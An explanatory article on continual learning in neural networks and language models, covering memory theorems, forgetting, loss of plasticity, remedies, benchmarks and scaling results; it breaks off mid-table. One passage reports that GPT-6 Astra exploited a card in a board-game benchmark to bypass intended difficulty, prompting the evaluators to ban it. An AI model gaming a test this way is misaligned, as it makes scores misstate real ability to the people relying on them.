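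Patel disagrees about the size of the effect. He guessed in June 2025 that less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear if AI progress stopped, because models that could not build up context could not work as real employees. Neither position establishes whether continual learning is a prerequisite for AGI, since a system could transform the economy by doing a few kinds of work extremely well and still lack a person's breadth.

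### What a general agent must store

Yamin and colleagues' theorems address necessity more directly. Suppose the same invoice arrives at two firms, one of which always pays at once and the other after thirty days. An assistant that serves both well must remember which firm it is working for, because the invoice is the same at both. Yamin and colleagues prove a general version for any agent that does nearly as well as possible in every environment it might face. If two environments look the same at some point but require different actions there, the agent's memory must distinguish them.

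They also calculate how different the memories must be. Let ε be the most that the agent loses on average compared with the best policy, ρ the minimum chance that a good agent reaches the point of decision, and g the cost of a wrong choice there. If we ignore the discounting of later rewards, the two distributions of memory contents must be at least

1 − 2ε / (ρg)

apart, on a scale where 0 means identical and 1 means no overlap. If every good agent reaches that point, a wrong choice costs 1 and the agent loses at most 0.1, the distance is at least 0.8. The reasoning is simple. Such an agent chooses a given action at least 90% of the time in one environment and at most 10% in the other, and only its memory can account for the difference.

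Yamin and colleagues tested this in a small simulated world called ForkWorld, where a corridor leads to a junction with an upper and a lower arm. The agent has to reach the end of one arm, but in some episodes the "up" and "down" controls are swapped without warning. An agent without memory can succeed at most half the time, and the one they trained succeeded only 19% of the time because contradictory feedback left it wavering at the junction. An agent that could see its last three steps succeeded 88% of the time. Two recurrent networks, which carry an internal state from step to step, reached 75% and 78%.

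The researchers then tried to predict from each agent's internal activity whether the controls were swapped. Their predictions were no better than chance when an agent first reached the junction, because nothing in the corridor shows whether the controls are swapped. Once an agent with memory had tried one arm and come back, the predictions were right at least 97% of the time.

Another of their theorems links memory to the world models that Richens and colleagues studied. If an agent's memory is good enough to estimate how well each action would serve a wide range of short-term goals, an observer can reconstruct from that memory roughly what each action does. In ForkWorld, using one recurrent network's memory to predict the next position at the junction reduced the error from 46% to 17%, while using the activity of the agent without memory did not reduce it.

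None of this requires changing the weights. Yamin and colleagues define memory as any function of the agent's history, which covers a context window, a file of notes and updated weights. After their training had ended, the ForkWorld agents worked out whether the controls were swapped, and the most successful agent with memory relied on a short record of recent steps. The only differences the theorem requires an agent to store are those that call for different actions. Twenty independent yes-or-no facts about a client allow about a million combinations but take up only twenty bits.

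A general agent that has to discover its circumstances therefore needs memory, and it must keep updating that memory if its circumstances keep changing. The case for storing the memory in a network's weights is practical, based on cost, speed and the benefits of compression. It depends partly on whether the network can keep updating its weights without losing old skills or the ability to learn new ones.

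## Why neural networks forget and stop learning, and what prevents it

A network that keeps updating its weights can fail in two ways. In catastrophic forgetting, it learns a new task but gets worse at old ones. In loss of plasticity, it gradually becomes unable to learn anything new. Early research concentrated on forgetting, and loss of plasticity became a major concern only recently, according to *A Survey of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Pan, Yang et al., 2025).

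### How a new task overwrites an old one

Suppose a delivery robot sets its speed using three weights, a, b and c, which all start at 0. Its speed is a + b on a dry road and a + c on ice, so both tasks share a. The robot trains on dry roads first, where the right speed is 20 km/h. Gradient descent, the usual training method, changes each weight in proportion to its effect on the error, so a and b both rise to 10.

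Then winter comes, and the right speed on ice is 4 km/h. The robot starts at 10 km/h on ice, and training lowers a and c equally, to 7 and −3. Its speed on ice is now correct, but its speed on a dry road has dropped to 17 km/h. The updates depended only on errors made on ice, so they did not correct this drop.

The robot had enough capacity for both tasks, because the weights a = 8, b = 12 and c = −4 give the right speed on both surfaces. Gradient descent would have reached these weights if the robot had kept practising on dry roads while it learned about ice.

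In a standard measure that Pan and colleagues describe, forgetting is the score on a task just after learning it minus the score at the end of all training, or zero if the score has not fallen. A robot that made 90% of its dry-road deliveries on time in autumn and 60% in spring has a forgetting score of 0.3.

Preventing one failure can worsen the other. Freezing a at 10 keeps the dry-road speed unchanged, but only c can adapt to ice. With a step size of 0.1, removing 99% of the error then takes 44 updates, instead of 21 when both weights can change. If c is stuck as well, the robot can't learn to slow down. Resetting weights can restore a real network's ability to learn, but resetting a to 0 would halve the robot's speed on dry roads. Loss of plasticity can also increase forgetting. If c is stuck and a is free, a has to make the whole correction, and the dry-road speed drops to 14, instead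 of 17 when both weights can change.

### How a network stops learning

*Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) established that modern networks lose plasticity. Its main test, Continual ImageNet, is a long sequence of picture-sorting tasks. In each task, the network trains on 1,200 pictures of two kinds of thing, such as cats and houses, and then classifies 200 new ones. The next task uses a different pair. The tasks do not get harder, so a fall in accuracy means the network is learning less well.

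The deep network's accuracy reached 88% on the early tasks, but by the 2,000th task it was near or below that of a linear network at every step size. A linear network multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results. It has no intermediate layers that could learn to detect edges or ears, so a deep network that does no better has lost the benefit of its depth. An earlier paper, *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (Dohare, 2023), reports a fall from 89% to 77%.

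*Plastic Learning with Deep Fourier Features* (2024) proves that linear learners keep their plasticity, which makes the linear network a stable baseline. In Continual ImageNet it could not have deteriorated anyway, because the researchers reset every network's output layer at the start of each task, and a linear network has no other layers.

Dohare and colleagues also trained a simulated ant-like robot to walk using PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Every 2 million steps, they changed the friction between its feet and the floor. PPO did well until the first change and got worse with each one after that.

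Even when the friction stayed constant, the ant's performance improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps it was failing every episode. A reinforcement learning agent's data can change in a constant environment because its behaviour affects what it experiences. Researchers typically run this kind of experiment for only 3 million steps, so they would have missed the collapse. Dohare and colleagues attribute the collapse to the agent forgetting how to walk well and then being unable to relearn it.

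Three changes inside the networks accompanied the loss of plasticity:

- **Dead units.** Many networks use units called ReLUs, which output 0 whenever their input is negative. If the input becomes negative for every example, the unit always outputs 0 and gradient descent stops changing its incoming weights. In a test with scrambled images of handwritten digits, up to 25% of units died over 800 tasks.
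- **Large weights.** The average size of the weights kept growing, which tends to slow gradient descent.
- **Less varied features.** The units' outputs became more alike. The effective rank measures this as exp(−Σ pₖ log pₖ), where pₖ is the share of the kth independent pattern in a layer's outputs. Four equally strong patterns give an effective rank of 4. If one pattern has a 97% share and the others have 1% each, it is about 1.2.

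These three symptoms don't fully explain the loss of plasticity. Dropout, a common technique that randomly switches off units during training, made the loss worse without worsening any of the symptoms.

Wang, Srinivasa and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, prove that a network can have highly varied features and still be completely unable to learn a task. For instance, its features might distinguish 98 out of 100 inputs but not respond at all to the two whose answers it still has to learn. They propose a different measure, optimisation readiness:

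readiness = (‖g‖² / L) × ‖g‖² / (‖g‖² + V)

Here L is the network's current error on the new task, g is the gradient averaged over all the data, and V is how much the gradient varies between small batches. Readiness is high when the gradient is large relative to the remaining error and consistent from batch to batch.

Wang and colleagues tested how often each measure correctly predicted which of two saved versions of a network would improve more from one further update. Readiness was correct 99% of the time on a slowly changing prediction task and 91% on the scrambled digits, compared with 70% and 86% for effective rank. The share of active units was correct only 35% of the time on the digits, which is worse than guessing. These networks had at most three hidden layers of 100 units, and none was trained by reinforcement learning. Readiness also requires labelled examples of the new task,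 so it can't be used to predict trouble with a task nobody has foreseen.

### Continual backpropagation

A new network learns well partly because its weights are small and random, and training gradually removes that randomness. Dohare and colleagues' remedy, continual backpropagation, keeps putting a little back. It does the following at every update:

1. The network makes a prediction, and ordinary training adjusts the weights to reduce the error.
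2. Each hidden unit's age rises by 1, and the algorithm updates its usefulness:

   new usefulness = 0.99 × old usefulness + 0.01 × |output| × (sum of the sizes of its outgoing weights)

3. In each layer, the algorithm counts the units older than a set age, multiplies that number by a small replacement rate and adds the result to a running total.
4. When the total passes 1, the algorithm chooses the least useful of these older units. It gives the unit new random incoming weights, sets its outgoing weights, usefulness and age to 0, and subtracts 1 from the total.

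For example, a unit with an output of 2 and outgoing weights of 0.5, −0.3 and 0.2 contributes 2 × (0.5 + 0.3 + 0.2) = 2. This would raise a usefulness of 1 to 1.01.

The outgoing weights start at 0 so that the new unit doesn't disturb what the network already does. But this also makes the unit's usefulness 0, so without the age limit the algorithm would immediately replace it. In a layer of 512 units with a replacement rate of 1 in 100,000, the algorithm replaces only about one unit every 200 updates.

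Continual backpropagation maintained accuracy on Continual ImageNet for 5,000 tasks. On the last task, the network reached its best accuracy after 10 passes through the training images, while a new network needed about 125, so the older network had kept something useful from earlier tasks. When the researchers combined the method with a small penalty on large weights, the ant with constant friction kept improving throughout its 50 million steps.

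The method does not prevent forgetting, because it measures usefulness only on current data. A unit that responds only to ice would output nothing all summer. After 500 updates, its usefulness would be below 1% of its winter value, so it would be among the first units the method replaces. Dohare and colleagues suggest using a longer-term measure that takes into account which units were useful in the past.

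### Other remedies

Replay means continuing to train on old data along with the new. Dohare and colleagues tested an extreme form, in which a network learned to recognise 100 kinds of object, five at a time, while always training on every kind introduced so far. It recognised the early kinds as well as the late ones, but its accuracy on all 100 was 5% lower than that of a network trained from scratch on the same data. Replay had prevented forgetting but not loss of plasticity. Adding continual backpropagation eliminated the difference in accuracy.

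Regularisation penalises some changes to the weights. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), for example, penalises changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks. Another approach keeps separate parameters for each task. *Beyond Single-Model Optimization* (Lillo and Cheney, 2026) compared both approaches with a new method, TeLAPA, on a repeating sequence of small grid-world puzzles, such as finding a key to open a door. The pass mark for each puzzle was 90% of the average peak success rate of agents trained on it from scratch.

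| Method | Average success rate | Tasks passed in initial training | Change in success on those tasks by the end | Tasks above the pass mark at the end | Steps needed to reach the pass mark on a return visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network, trained on each task in turn | 59% | 37% | −70% | 14% | 6.6 million |
| EWC | 49% | 41% | −2% | 5% | 5.6 million |
| One stored policy per task | 53% | 30% | +1% | 24% | 5.5 million |
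| TeLAPA | 71% | 50% | −63% | 25% | 3.4 million |

EWC and separate policies almost eliminated forgetting, but their average success rates were lower than the unprotected network's. The agent with separate policies started every new task from scratch and passed fewer of them. EWC's success rates fell only slightly on average, but few of its tasks were still above the pass mark at the end, perhaps because it had barely passed them.

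After learning a task, TeLAPA creates variations on its policy and keeps around 256 that perform well but behave differently. When another task arrives, it briefly tries a varied selection of stored policies and starts from one that looks easy to adapt. It still forgot a great deal, but it passed more tasks and usually relearned old ones faster, although the margins of error on relearning times were wide. In 35.5% of task pairs, the best policy for the old task was a worse starting point for the new one than another policy that was also good at the old task.

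TeLAPA took 30% longer than training one network and needed 53 gigabytes of memory, which is a lot for small puzzles. Pan and colleagues point out that with unlimited resources, an agent could store all its data and train a separate model for every task. They therefore count learning many tasks with limited resources as a third requirement of continual reinforcement learning, alongside retaining old skills and learning new ones.

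Other methods aim mainly at plasticity. L2 regularisation, which pulls all weights towards zero, let networks keep improving on Continual ImageNet for at least 5,000 tasks. But with the ant, the regularisation had to be so strong that the agent got stuck with a mediocre way of walking. ReDo resets inactive units and uses a different measure of usefulness from continual backpropagation. In a preliminary test by Dohare and colleagues, it did much better than ordinary PPO on the ant, but its performance still deteriorated.

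Layer normalisation rescales the outputs of each layer to a standard range. Mesbahi, Panahi and colleagues (2024), in *K-percent Evaluation for Lifelong Reinforcement Learning*, found it the most consistent remedy for an agent balancing a pole on a cart. But it failed in Jelly Bean World, a game about collecting objects whose values change, and was sometimes worse than no remedy.

Changing the activation function, the rule that turns a unit's input into its output, can stop units from dying. An ordinary ReLU replaces negative inputs with 0, while a leaky ReLU multiplies them by a small slope, so the unit can still learn. *Activation Function Design Sustains Plasticity in Continual Learning* (Lillo and Cheney, 2025) compared 11 activation functions on the same set of pictures. When the network trained on all the classes together, a leaky ReLU with a random slope scored 74% and an ordinary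 ReLU 72%. When the classes arrived in sequence, the leaky version scored 33% and the ordinary one 24%. These lower scores probably reflect forgetting as well as loss of plasticity.

The best slopes were between 0.6 and 0.9. A slope of 1 would make the unit linear, and a network of linear units can't learn complex features however many layers it has. *Plastic Learning with Deep Fourier Features* proposes an activation function that balances linearity and nonlinearity. But in Lillo and Cheney's grid-world puzzles, a network using it averaged a 39% success rate, compared with 59% for the ordinary network.

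### Remembering instead of relearning

An agent that can remember its situation may have less to relearn. *Forager* (Tang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a simple game in which an agent gathers mushrooms but sees only the nearby squares. The same two colours of mushroom grow in two regions, but only one colour is profitable, and only in one region. The profitable colour and region both change every 250,000 steps.

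PPO got far worse as the changes accumulated. DQN, an algorithm that stores past experience and keeps training on it, got only slightly worse. L2 Init, which pulls weights towards their starting values, stopped PPO's decline. ReDo helped DQN, but a method that combines a permanent network with a temporary one did not. None of these methods brought an agent's performance close to that of a search program that was given the position and value of every mushroom.

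Memory helped more. Adding a fading average of recent rewards to DQN's input improved it as much as the best remedy. PPO with a recurrent network showed no loss of plasticity and nearly matched the search program. It still needed to update its weights, since its performance dropped sharply when the researchers froze them halfway through. In ForkWorld, by contrast, agents with frozen weights could work out from memory alone whether their controls were swapped.

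### When the world changes gradually

Most tests of plasticity switch tasks abruptly. Liu and Mou (2026), in *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, examined whether abrupt switches exaggerate the loss of plasticity. In one test, a network had to memorise random labels for images of digits, and each new task assigned new labels. When the labels changed abruptly, accuracy on the training images fell from 100% to chance after 50 tasks. When they changed in 50 small steps, accuracy stayed almost perfect. Changing them in two larger steps helped only partly. A small language network that learned a series of ciphers showed the same pattern.

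Liu and Mou describe the error as a landscape in which each setting of the weights is a place and good settings lie at the bottom of valleys. An abrupt change can leave the network far from any good valley, but after a small change it is still on the slope of the same valley, and gradient descent can follow the valley as it moves. They prove that this works if each change shifts the valley only slightly and barely alters its shape.

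Slowness may not fully explain their results. One of their methods moves between two sets of labels by first training the network to assign equal probability to every label, which may act as a gentle reset. Another mixes examples from the old and new tasks, which is similar to replay.

Networks can also lose plasticity when change is gradual. Dohare and colleagues trained networks on a prediction task in which one input bit flipped at a time, and the networks lost plasticity with all six activation functions tested. Those networks had only five hidden units, but the ant's larger network collapsed even though its environment never changed. Abrupt changes therefore seem to worsen loss of plasticity but not to be its only cause.

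Plasticity loss also depends on the number of tasks. In the test with 100 kinds of object, earlier learning helped the network until it had trained on about 40 of them. Dohare and colleagues expect their method to bring little benefit when developers train a network once and then adapt it to a few further tasks, as they often do with language models. Larger networks lost less plasticity on the scrambled digits, though even the largest lost some.

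### How tuning flatters published methods

Before training starts, researchers have to choose settings such as the step size and how often the agent tries random actions. DQN has more than 14 of these. Researchers usually try many combinations, running each for the agent's entire lifetime, and report the best. But the operator of a water treatment plant can't repeat the same ten years with each combination.

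Mesbahi and colleagues tuned DQN on only the first 1% of its lifetime, which was 100,000 of 10 million steps in a game about catching falling objects. The agent's performance collapsed after the tuning period. Short tuning had selected a step size ten times larger than tuning over the whole lifetime did, which made the agent learn fast at first but harmed its performance later. A simulated four-legged robot, tuned on walking, learned almost nothing when its task changed to running.

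Several plasticity remedies made these agents much more robust, which is stronger evidence for the remedies than results from tuning over a whole lifetime. But no remedy worked everywhere. Penalising movement away from the starting weights worked best in Jelly Bean World but made the four-legged robot perform worse.

This criticism also applies to Dohare and colleagues' results on Continual ImageNet. They chose the settings for continual backpropagation and competing methods by average accuracy over all 5,000 tasks. Ordinary training lost plasticity at every step size they tried, so poor tuning is unlikely to explain that failure. But the remedies might do less well if researchers had to choose the settings in advance. In the ant experiment, continual backpropagation's results were sensitive to the replacement rate.

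### How small the test environments are

The Atari games that researchers often use to test reinforcement learning need only 128 bytes of working memory, as Tang and colleagues point out, while an early version of DQN had over 1.7 million weights. The agent is far larger than its world, the reverse of what the big world hypothesis describes. Many papers on continual learning add a change to a familiar game, creating a version that often nobody uses again. These tests differ greatly from the commercial systems that Behdin and colleagues analyse, such as Lyft's, which must handle a whole city of drivers and passengers.

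Forager is also deliberately simple, with no realistic physics and only four possible moves, but every agent that Tang and colleagues tried failed at its hardest version. That version has four regions, each with its own species of mushroom, whose value keeps fluctuating. When the agent has eaten 10,000 mushrooms of one species, that species dies out and is replaced by a new one with a different colour and different rewards. A signal occasionally shows which region is best, and the agent has to remember it.

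All the agents stopped improving early in the 10 million steps. They stayed well below a search program that saw no further than they did but was given each mushroom's current value. Recurrent PPO, which had almost matched the search program in the two-region game, did only slightly better than the other agents, even when given a record of recent rewards.

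## How language models learn after training

Most developers of language models avoid forgetting and loss of plasticity by keeping a model's weights fixed once it is in use. Telling a chatbot that it gave a good answer does not change its weights, as Transformer explains. This is partly a safeguard, because if every conversation updated the model, malicious users could teach it racist views and well-meant corrections could eventually overwrite its original training. Many evaluation and alignment methods also assume a single, unchanging model, according to *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025).

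### How a frozen model adapts

Deployed systems adapt by changing the text the model receives. Suppose a model prepares invoices for a firm, and the owner asks for them in euros because her bank charges for converting other currencies. While that message stays in the context window, the model has both the instruction and the reason for it.

When the context window fills up, the harness usually has the model write a summary that replaces the earlier text, a process called compaction. The summary might keep "invoices in euros" but drop the reason, which is that the owner's bank charges to convert currencies. If the owner then moved to a bank that converts them for free, the model could not infer that the rule no longer mattered.

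Saved notes last from one session to the next but, as with summaries, the model has to judge in advance what will matter. It can also give a note too much weight. *Prosaic Continual Learning* reports that the model Kimi K2.5 kept bringing up a saved note that had nothing to do with the conversation, while Claude ignored it. But *Coasean economics of agent swarms* says that Claude's memory system routinely adds irrelevant facts, for example by linking a question about fruit flies to the user's job search.

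Retrieval-augmented generation, which researchers at Meta introduced in 2020, keeps the records outside the context. The harness searches a database for passages relevant to the current request and gives the model only those. This method can cover years of correspondence, but it works best when a particular passage contains the answer. If the owner has slightly softened every payment reminder the model drafted, the lesson is spread over hundreds of edits and isn't written in any one of them.

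OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra can find requirements and test results in its earlier messages and tool outputs even if they are missing from its notes. The company introduced this as an experimental setting in its coding tool, Codex, and planned to make it the default within weeks. Astra did better on ACED when it could see the full history, and its score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 62.7% to 99.9% with an adapter that preserved its reasoning between calls, as Buntz (2026) reports in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*.

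Developers also release retrained models from time to time. A new version's training data covers more recent events, but it would not normally include how one firm likes its reminders worded.

### Whether agents improve with practice

An agent that does well on its fiftieth task may simply have been good from the start. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, separate the two by running each system twice, once with its accumulated experience and once starting afresh on every problem. They then calculate

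gain = (score with experience − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

A system that scores 0.40 without experience and 0.55 with it, out of a possible 1, has a gain of 25%.

In one of the six tasks, an agent answers 40 questions about a database of product reviews. The tables have obscure names, and some prices are in cents while others are in dollars. The agent scores higher if it uses fewer exploratory queries, so it should do better as it learns the layout. Halfway through, a migration renames the tables and makes some of the agent's knowledge outdated. The other tasks include playing poker, forecasting sales and working in an unfamiliar codebase.

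| How the system kept its experience | Gain with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gain with GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Full history in the context window | 25.4% | 20.1% |
| Coding agent with automatic compaction (Claude Code or Codex) | 23.9% | 14.6% |
| Notepad that the model edits | 18.2% | 7.8% |
| Automatic extraction and retrieval of facts (Mem0) | not tested | 20.2% |
| Playbook updated after each problem (ACE) | not tested | 8.6% |

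The best system achieved only about a quarter of the improvement available to it. Keeping the full history worked better than a notepad for both models, although the margins of error are several points wide. ACE cost more to run than any other system and gained little. The agents often kept mistaken early beliefs even after feedback showed their answers were wrong. They learned least from a set of epidemiological studies, where confounded data seemed to mislead them. Weak causal inference may therefore also limit what an agent learns from experience.

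These sequences are only tens of problems long, and Asawa and colleagues tested models from no later than spring 2026. The research organisation Epoch AI has tested newer models over longer periods of practice. Its test uses *Earthborne Rangers*, an obscure card-based board game in which a player explores a wilderness and can complete up to 21 objectives. An experienced player takes two to four hours to play through the opening section once, so ten playthroughs would take about a working week.

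Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 2026) reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did not improve over 30 playthroughs of a game in which damage removes cards from the player's deck and the day ends when the deck runs out. GPT-5.5 and Opus lost 2.1 cards per round to damage, compared with 0.6 for an expert and 3.5 for random play. The models also tried few different decks, although the best deck may allow twice the score of the worst. A strategy guide by an experienced player added only 2 to 3.5 objectives, so the models' bad notes were not their only problem. A later, more detailed guide helped more.

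Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* compares a model's score after a run of practice games with its score when it gets only two playthroughs and has to do its best immediately. At the end of July, models scored the same or worse after practice. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 achieved five more objectives with ten playthroughs than with two in one version of the test, and other leading models achieved two or three more. The models' weights were frozen, so the improvement came from notes and summaries.

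GPT-6 Astra did so well at first that Epoch AI banned a card from the game to measure broader learning. Astra, like the best human player, had worked out how to exploit the card to bypass much of the difficulty of travel and fatigue. An outside audit in July found that agents left contradictions in their notes and filled the notes with anecdotes instead of strategy. Epoch chose not to force the agents to tidy their notes, because it regards keeping good notes as part of the ability it wants to measure.

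*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) tests agents on 120 professional tasks, each with five assignments that build on one another. For example, an engineer first reviews faults in a computer chip's design, then tests and repairs them, and finally writes a notice for customers. An agent must meet every item on a checklist, 27 on average, before it can move on. Even with feedback and a second attempt after each failure, the best system, Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, completed 48% of the 600 assignments, and all five assignments in 28 of the tasks.

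These scores are hard to interpret as evidence about learning. An agent that fails an early assignment automatically fails the later ones, which also have longer checklists. Opus passed 86% of first assignments, and after each success it passed the next one 66% to 85% of the time, with no steady rise or fall. The benchmark did not rerun the agents with their memories erased before each task, so it can't show how much their experience helped. *ContinualSkillBench* (2026) makes a similar comparison by having agents attempt 100 related tasks both in sequence, saving skills as they go, and independently.

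### Adding new knowledge to the weights

The most direct way to update the weights without losing old knowledge is to mix old training data with the new, a form of replay. A developer who adds an equal amount of old text to a billion tokens of new text has to train on two billion tokens and keep the old data. Dohare and colleagues found with images that replay can prevent forgetting without preventing loss of plasticity.

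Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves the original weights frozen and trains a small addition to them. The weights in one layer of a network form a grid W, and LoRA replaces it with

W + BA

where B is a tall, narrow grid and A is a short, wide one. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights. If B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, they contain 65,536 weights between them, or 0.4% as many. Removing the adapter restores the original model exactly, although the model may still do worse at old tasks while the adapter is switched on.

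According to Transformer, an adapter takes up about as much memory as a short iPhone video, and Google lets business customers use LoRA to adjust its Gemini models. A firm could have its own adapter while sharing the large frozen model with other customers, which might avoid much of the cost Patel expects from personal weights. But LoRA suits small changes. Transformer compares an adapter to a sticky note in a cookbook, and turning the cookbook into a motorcycle repair manual would take a great many notes.

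Someone still has to decide what an adapter should learn and when. Titans, an architecture that Google Research published in December 2024, automates part of this. It attaches a small memory network to a larger core model and updates the memory's weights while the system is running. More surprising inputs cause larger updates. If a supplier's bills are always around €500, a bill for €510 barely changes the memory, while one for €50,000 changes it a lot. The core model stays frozen, which protects its general knowledge but limits learning to the memory network.

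Nested Learning, which Google published in November 2025, extends this idea to the whole network. Parts of the network update at different rates, so fast parts can adapt to the current conversation while slower ones learn lasting patterns, and the deepest layers hardly change. Google built a prototype called Hope on top of Titans. IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory* reports that Hope predicted text better than a standard transformer and answered more common-sense questions correctly. Hope and Titans also outperformed two rival designs, Mamba 2 and TTT, at finding a single fact hidden in a long text.

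Finding a hidden fact tests memory, and a system could pass that test without getting better at a job. Gabe Goodhart of IBM said the results suggest that spreading updates over several timescales can reduce forgetting, but do not resolve the problem. He also pointed out that businesses trust a model partly because it works the same way from one day to the next.

Self-adapting language models (SEAL), which Zweiger, Pari and colleagues introduced in 2025, write their own training material. Given a new document, the model might list the document's implications, train on that list and then take a test. Reinforcement learning trains the model to write material that improves its test results. However, Asawa and colleagues note that researchers have judged such methods by how well they insert facts or learn a task from a supplied training set. These tests do not directly measure whether a system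 improves through its own work.

### Why reinforcement learning forgets less

How much a model forgets also depends on where its training answers come from. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns to reproduce answers supplied by someone else, whereas in reinforcement learning it learns from its own. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared the two by training Qwen 2.5, a language model with 3 billion weights, on mathematics, chemistry questions or the use of software tools. It then tested the model on unrelated abilities, including common sense, general knowledge and programming.

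Researchers trained dozens of models with reinforcement learning or supervised fine-tuning, varying the settings, and compared the best trade-offs each method achieved between learning a new task and keeping existing abilities. With reinforcement learning, performance on unrelated tests hardly changed as the model improved at its new task. Supervised fine-tuning could produce the same improvement, but only with substantial forgetting, and in mathematics even small gains came with a sharp loss of other abilities. The researchers found a similar difference when they taught a 7-billion-weight robot-control model to pick up a can with a robot arm, then tested it on opening and closing drawers.

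The explanation involves the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the trained model's answers have moved from the original's:

KL = Σ p × log(p / q)

Here p is the original model's probability for an answer, q is the new model's, and the sum covers every possible answer. Suppose a model sees a handwritten 4 and has to name any even digit. At first it answers "4" 60% of the time, "8" 20% and "7" 20%. Two trained versions might both be right 99% of the time:

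| Answer | Original model | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|---|
| "4" | 60% | 74% | 1% |
| "8" | 20% | 25% | 98% |
| "7" (wrong) | 20% | 1% | 1% |
| KL divergence from the original | 0 | 0.43 | 2.74 |

Reinforcement learning tends to produce something like version A. The model generates "4" and "8" about as often as it did before, both earn a reward, and both become more likely. In supervised fine-tuning, the supplied answer might always be "8". Training would then push the model towards version B, which changes its behaviour much more but is no more accurate.

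Shenfeld and colleagues ran a similar experiment with a small network that had also learned to recognise clothes. Whichever training method they used, the KL divergence on the digits explained 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothes, compared with 71% of the variation in forgetting in the language models. The size of the weight changes did not consistently predict forgetting. When the researchers used supervised fine-tuning on the correct answers that minimised the divergence, the network forgot even less than it did with reinforcement learning.

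This is encouraging because developers can measure the divergence without keeping all the old data or knowing which abilities are at risk. But each language model learned only one new task, so the experiment does not show what would happen after hundreds of updates. Reinforcement learning can only reinforce answers that the model already gives sometimes. It could gradually make payment reminders more polite, but it couldn't teach the model a client's account number, which the model would almost never guess.

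Evidence on whether larger models forget less is mixed. Shenfeld and colleagues cite research in which greater size and more pretraining made models more robust, while Transformer refers to some evidence that larger language models forget more.

### Loss of plasticity at larger scale

Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, tested whether language models also lose the ability to learn. They used transformers of eight sizes, from 5 million to 314 million weights (excluding token embeddings). They trained each model on 5 billion tokens of English, then the same amount of Chinese, French, Japanese, Spanish, German, Portuguese and Russian, and then repeated the cycle. The longest runs had 48 cycles.

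After each cycle, the researchers trained a copy of the model on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese and then discarded the copy, so Vietnamese was always new to the model. They measured the copy's average error during this training, which was lower when the copy learned faster.

All the models eventually got worse at learning Vietnamese. The two smallest deteriorated straight after the first cycle, and the 83-million-weight model after the seventh. The largest first benefited from the other languages, which lowered its error by more than 1.5%, before its error began to rise. These are small changes compared with the collapse of the walking ant in Dohare and colleagues' experiments. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues estimated when the decline begins as

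T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × P^0.8269

where P is the number of weights and T is the number of 5-billion-token blocks. A model ten times larger therefore lasts only about 6.7 times as long. The formula predicts that a model with 1 billion weights would begin to decline after 1.8 trillion tokens, and one with 7 billion after about 9 trillion. This fits earlier research by Springer and colleagues, who found that 1-billion-weight models became harder to fine-tune after more than 2 trillion tokens, but saw no consistent decline in 7-billion-weight models trained for 2 trillion.

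The three smallest models also lost plasticity when trained on all eight languages mixed together, so abrupt switches between languages were not the only cause. After 475 billion tokens of mixed text, the 27-million-weight model became worse at learning Vietnamese than it had been at its first test. When the languages came one at a time, this happened after 320 billion tokens.

Changes inside the networks did not fully explain the decline in plasticity. In the 53-million-weight model, more than 95% of the units in one layer became almost inactive. But in the 12-million-weight model, which lost the most plasticity, the share of inactive units stopped rising after the fifth cycle.

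Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues conclude that scale delays loss of plasticity but cannot prevent it. The delay may still be long enough for many purposes. For a model with 100 billion weights, their formula gives a delay of about 80 trillion tokens, far more than the few million an employee might take in over six months. Pretraining would use up part of that total, and the estimate is rough because such a model is over 300 times larger than any they tested. Even so, loss of plasticity is unlikely to stop a large model from learning one firm's work.

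### The prediction for 2026

In August 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had some evidence that continual learning was "not as difficult as it seems". His colleague Sholto Douglas predicted that it would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026, Transformer reports. gu-log's *Anthropic Researcher's Bold 2026 Prediction* (2026) traces the prediction to the podcast *No Priors*.

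The results published by early December 2026 only partly support Douglas's prediction, though "satisfying" is not a precise standard. Leading agents had begun to improve at an unfamiliar game over a week's worth of practice, which they could not do in July. But the gains were uneven and depended on what the agents wrote down.

Researchers outside Anthropic still treated continual learning as an open problem. In September, Beren Millidge, a co-author of the plasticity study and chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, discussed it with Patel (2026) in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*. Asked what technical reason might prevent superintelligence from transforming the world by 2036, Millidge said that continual learning might remain unsolved and models might also generalise poorly, though he thought this unlikely.

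Researchers have not yet found a way for language models to turn months of varied work into lasting skill. A system would have to select which experiences to learn from, often without a score for the quality of its work, and then update its weights repeatedly without damaging its other abilities. Learning from use is easier for Cursor Tab, because programmers accept or reject each code suggestion immediately. If an assistant softens a payment reminder and the client pays, it may never receive evidence of whether the softer wording was the reason.

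## What generalisable reasoning is and how to tell it from recall

An assistant that softens a payment reminder may have worked out something about the client, or it may be repeating a phrase from thousands of other letters. The reminder could be identical either way, so to tell reasoning from recall, we have to give the assistant a case unlike those it learned from. A case can be new in several ways.

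### Four degrees of generalisation

Suppose a system has practised two instructions on words of three to five letters. "Reverse" turns CAT into TAC, and "double" turns CAT into CCAATT.

| What is new | Test | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| The example | Reverse LAMP | PMAL |
| The combination | Reverse LAMP, then double the result | PPMMAALL |
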